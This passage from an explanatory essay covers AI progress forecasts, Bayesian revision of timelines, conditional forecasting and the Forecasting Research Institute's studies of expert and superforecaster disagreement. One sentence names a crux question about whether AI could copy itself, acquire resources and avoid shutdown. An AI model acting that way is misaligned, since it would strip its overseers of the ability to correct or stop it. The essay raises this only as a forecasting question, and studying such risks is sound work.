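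The August update also changed the definition of the forecast. The dates now assume that AI advances as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Someone who gives the Automated Coder a 60% chance by 2029 on that assumption, and thinks there is a one-in-three chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, would give 40% overall. Comparing the new dates with the team's earlier ones, or with LEAP's, can therefore exaggerate the difference in views.

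The November revision did follow new evidence. thezvi quotes Lifland as saying that his median forecast for an AI that surpasses human AI researchers had moved from about 2030 to 2027. The largest reason was METR's report on Anthropic, which attributed perhaps 80% of the company's acceleration to AI. The team had expected less acceleration from AI when it lengthened its timelines in December, so shortening them was reasonable.

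The size of the revision is harder to defend. To go from a 25% to a 50% chance of this milestone by the end of 2027, a forecaster needs evidence three times as likely if the milestone is coming by then as if it isn't. METR's report might be that strong on its own, but its estimate is very uncertain and covers only one company. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

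OpenAI published contrary evidence the same month. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, on a metric similar to METR's. If this result is twice as likely when the milestone won't arrive by the end of 2027 as when it will, her forecast falls from 50% back to 33%.

Kokotajlo had reportedly given the acceleration only about a 4% chance, but a surprising result doesn't always justify a large revision. If the result had a 4% chance under every account a forecaster takes seriously, it favours none of them. The forecaster should also count only new evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times six weeks before METR gave a figure near two. A forecaster who had believed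 Anthropic's estimate had much less to revise when METR's came out.

### Finding questions that would change minds

It is better to agree on a test before the result arrives, because afterwards each side can find a reason to dismiss it. The simplest way is for each person to make conditional forecasts, giving the probability of a long-range event if a nearer one happens and the probability if it doesn't.

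Suppose Anna gives rapid AI progress a 60% chance and Ben gives it 10%. They choose a test that will resolve in two years:

| | Chance that AI passes | Rapid progress if it passes | Rapid progress if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70% | 72% | 32% |
| Ben | 20% | 30% | 5% |

Their numbers are consistent because the weighted averages match their present forecasts: 0.7 × 72 + 0.3 × 32 = 60 for Anna, and 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 for Ben. A forecaster who treats a pass as evidence for fast progress must also treat a failure as evidence against it. If Ben had said that a pass would raise him to 30% and a failure would leave him at 10%, his average would be 14%, and he would have to change one of his numbers. The gap between Anna and Ben falls from 50 points to 42 if AI passes and to 27 if it fails.

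In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an "adversarial collaboration" that used conditional forecasts and brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned participants, all subject experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

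Participants spent many hours reading and debating, then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. The institute calls these questions cruxes. One was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

Neither group moved much towards the other. Even one of the best cruxes would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement because, as Matthews notes, so much exposure to them should have had a larger effect.

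The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years. These harms included large falls in population and very low wellbeing as well as extinction, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for 2100. But 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over that period. Part of the disagreement seems to be about how soon AI will become dangerous.

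### The pilot on AI-driven acceleration

A later pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute addressed the pace of progress more directly. Eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the probability that the pace of AI progress would at least triple before 2029.

The organisers measured progress in effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in methods. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its methods need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew by at least as large a factor in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

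| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

If AI passed this test, the gap between the groups would shrink from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters would change their forecasts. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating humans on RE-Bench, whose research tasks take about a day, because many of them already expected that by 2027. A high RE-Bench score would therefore do little to settle their disagreement.

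The experts' median forecast moved by only half a point, which is odd because success on the test should greatly help AI automate research. The experts may have already expected AI to pass, or thought other obstacles mattered more. The medians could also hide large changes in opposite directions, and with eight experts a single answer can make a difference. METR treats the results as only suggestive and says that some participants may have misunderstood the questions.

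The groups disagreed about what faster progress would do to society. The pilot asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. Superforecasters gave each a median chance below 0.5%, while the experts' medians were all above 18%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap. Superforecasters cited physical barriers and human intervention, similar to the reasons economists give for expecting slow effects. Testing capability won't settle this disagreement, so it needs separate tests.

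The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median LEAP expert's forecasts of the cybercrime losses that Americans will report to the FBI. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median forecast for 2028 is $35 billion if AI progress is slow through 2030, and $50 billion if it is rapid. Losses near either figure would be modest evidence for that pace, but they also depend on how many victims report a crime and how well companies defend themselves.

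### What would support the slow view

A fair set of tests should be able to strengthen the slow view as well as weaken it. Naam's data from inside AI companies suggest one such test. He estimates that AI agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. For Google, his estimate is about nine minutes. If OpenAI's figure doubled every seven months from October 2026, it would reach about one hour by the end of 2027. If it doubled every four months, it would reach three hours.

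These are possible tests for people who disagree about the pace, though they would need to settle the exact thresholds and measurements together:

| Test | Supports the slow view | Supports the fast view |
|---|---|---|
| Length of OpenAI's real tasks at 80% success, end of 2027 | Under 1 hour | Over 3 hours |
| Open-ended, month-long research projects, end of 2027 | AI still needs human researchers to direct it | AI beats human researchers |
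| AI's effect on the rate of progress at several leading companies, 2027 | Close to none | At least a doubling |
| Reported US cybercrime losses, 2028 | About $35 billion | About $50 billion |

The first three tests concern capability, and only the last concerns effects. Someone who expects rapid gains in capability but slow economic change could accept the fast result on all three without changing her forecast of employment. To test the slow view of effects, she would need to name a result, such as a large fall in white-collar jobs by a particular year. Annual GDP growth is a poor test for the next few years, because economists' median forecast of growth in 2030 is less than one percentage point higher if AI progress is rapid. An ordinary recession or boom could easily hide that difference.

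Slow results should also make people who expect fast progress less confident, even if each result changes their view only a little. The forecaster in the earlier example started with a 30% probability for the fast account, and AI had a 50% chance of passing the test under that account and a 10% chance under the slow one. One failure lowers her probability for the fast account to 19%, and three independent failures lower it to 7%. If one temporary shortage of computing power caused all three failures, she should stay near 19%, just as she should stay at 68% when one advance causes three successes.
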